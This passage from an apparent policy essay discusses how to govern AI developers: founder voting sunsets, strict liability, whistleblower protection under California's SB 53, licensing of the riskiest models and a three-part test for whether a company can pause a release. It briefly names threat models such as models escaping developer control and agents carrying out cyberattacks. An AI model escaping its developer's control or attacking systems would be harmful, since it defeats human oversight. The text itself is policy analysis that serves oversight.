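A fixed date may also lead a founder who will lose control in two years to hurry a favourite project. Gradually reducing the extra votes would weaken that incentive. The larger objection is that a sunset clause gives power to shareholders, who may not want more caution. Meta's outside shareholders voted heavily for equal voting rights but also heavily against the proposals on chatbots and child safety. Sunset clauses may still be worthwhile for investors, and they make a dangerous founder easier to remove after an accident. But they would do little to stop a profitable release beforehand.

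### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if nobody can prove it was careless. This would make owners bear more of the cost of a disaster, whoever controls the company. It also would not require a regulator to judge an unfamiliar technology in advance.

One objection to strict liability is that AI models have many uses, and a developer should not pay for every crime a customer commits. A law could limit strict liability to specified dangers, such as cyberattacks by the developer's own agents. That rule would cover the Hugging Face attack but not a fraudster's use of a chatbot to write emails.

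Owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so they would bear only part of the cost of the largest disasters. Compulsory insurance, which rocket launch companies already have to carry, would help with smaller ones. For larger ones, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. The developer would then pay for some of the risk while it still could. Courts would have to estimate how close an accident came to disaster, which would be difficult and would invite years of appeals.

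### Whistleblower protection

Protecting employees who report dangers costs little and does not delay safe products. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing critical risks who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly inform their directors about the reports.

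The list of recipients is limited partly because companies reasonably worry that staff will leak trade secrets. But the list does not expressly include outside evaluators, and OpenAI's dispute with the researchers it dismissed was partly about communications with METR, one such evaluator. Adding approved evaluators to the list would protect these conversations without letting employees send secrets to anyone they liked.

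Legal protection for whistleblowers also has to work quickly, as David Lochridge's abandoned complaint about OceanGate shows. A whistleblower law would be stronger if it required the agency handling a complaint to pass any safety warning immediately to the regulator that can inspect the product, before deciding whether the employee had suffered retaliation.

### Prior approval for the riskiest models

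A licensing rule could apply only to models that might give substantial help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, or that could escape their developer's control. The developer would submit its evidence, and a regulator with its own testers would approve the release, set conditions or refuse. The rule would bind all developers in the country, which would partly answer Anthropic's argument that a company that pauses alone only helps less careful rivals. Foreign developers could still release such models, although the regulator could require approval for any they sold in the country.

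Apollo Research points out that approval at release would miss dangers that arise during development. The rule would therefore need an earlier checkpoint, before a developer gives a highly capable model access to the internet or uses it widely inside the company. That would be more intrusive and would require inspectors who understand the work.

Delay also has a cost. If a model would bring $50 million of benefits a day, holding it back for a 90-day review would cost $4.5 billion. To be worthwhile, the review would have to cut the probability of a disaster that would do $100 billion of harm by at least 4.5 percentage points. For a $1 trillion disaster, the threshold is 0.45 points. Long reviews are therefore easier to justify for a few models with catastrophic risks than for every chatbot update. A short test might still have been worthwhile for Grok's image tool.

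Regulators can also become too close to the companies they oversee. FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists. NASA's separate chains of command suggest letting a regulator's technical staff record their disagreement and requiring their managers to explain any override in public.

The opposite danger is that a reviewer refuses too often. Officials who approve a fatal product can expect public blame, but few people will notice the benefits lost when they delay a good one. Written reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal would make refusals easier to challenge. But a missed deadline should not lead to automatic approval, because a developer could then submit incomplete evidence and wait. The same rules should apply to a veto inside a company, where a safety officer can also be wrong.

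### Sharma's test of a pause

Sharma offers a test that a board could apply without a new law. A company passes if it has the authority to pause a release, the money to sustain the pause, and consequences for anyone who bypasses it.

A company should state who can order a pause, what evidence triggers one, what must change before work resumes, and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause must record the reasons before the release. Griffin met that standard in 2006. OpenAI's announcement of Astra did not name the person who approved it.

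The second part is the 90-day financial exercise, which covers computing bills, promises to customers and employees' pay. Pay is included because staff whose bonuses depend on a launch have a reason to resist delay. OceanGate would have failed the exercise because it could not afford refunds. Anthropic could probably sustain a 90-day pause but not one of several years.

The third part is the hardest for a founder-controlled company. Sharma wants any bypass to go promptly to a board committee and to have clear consequences, but a founder who elects the directors can block a penalty. Sharma therefore also looks to customers, who can negotiate notice when promised protections change and, where feasible, a right to leave. A large business customer can enforce such a contract however many votes the founder holds, as NASA did with Crew Dragon. People who never bought the product have no contract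 to enforce, so they depend on a court or regulator to impose consequences.
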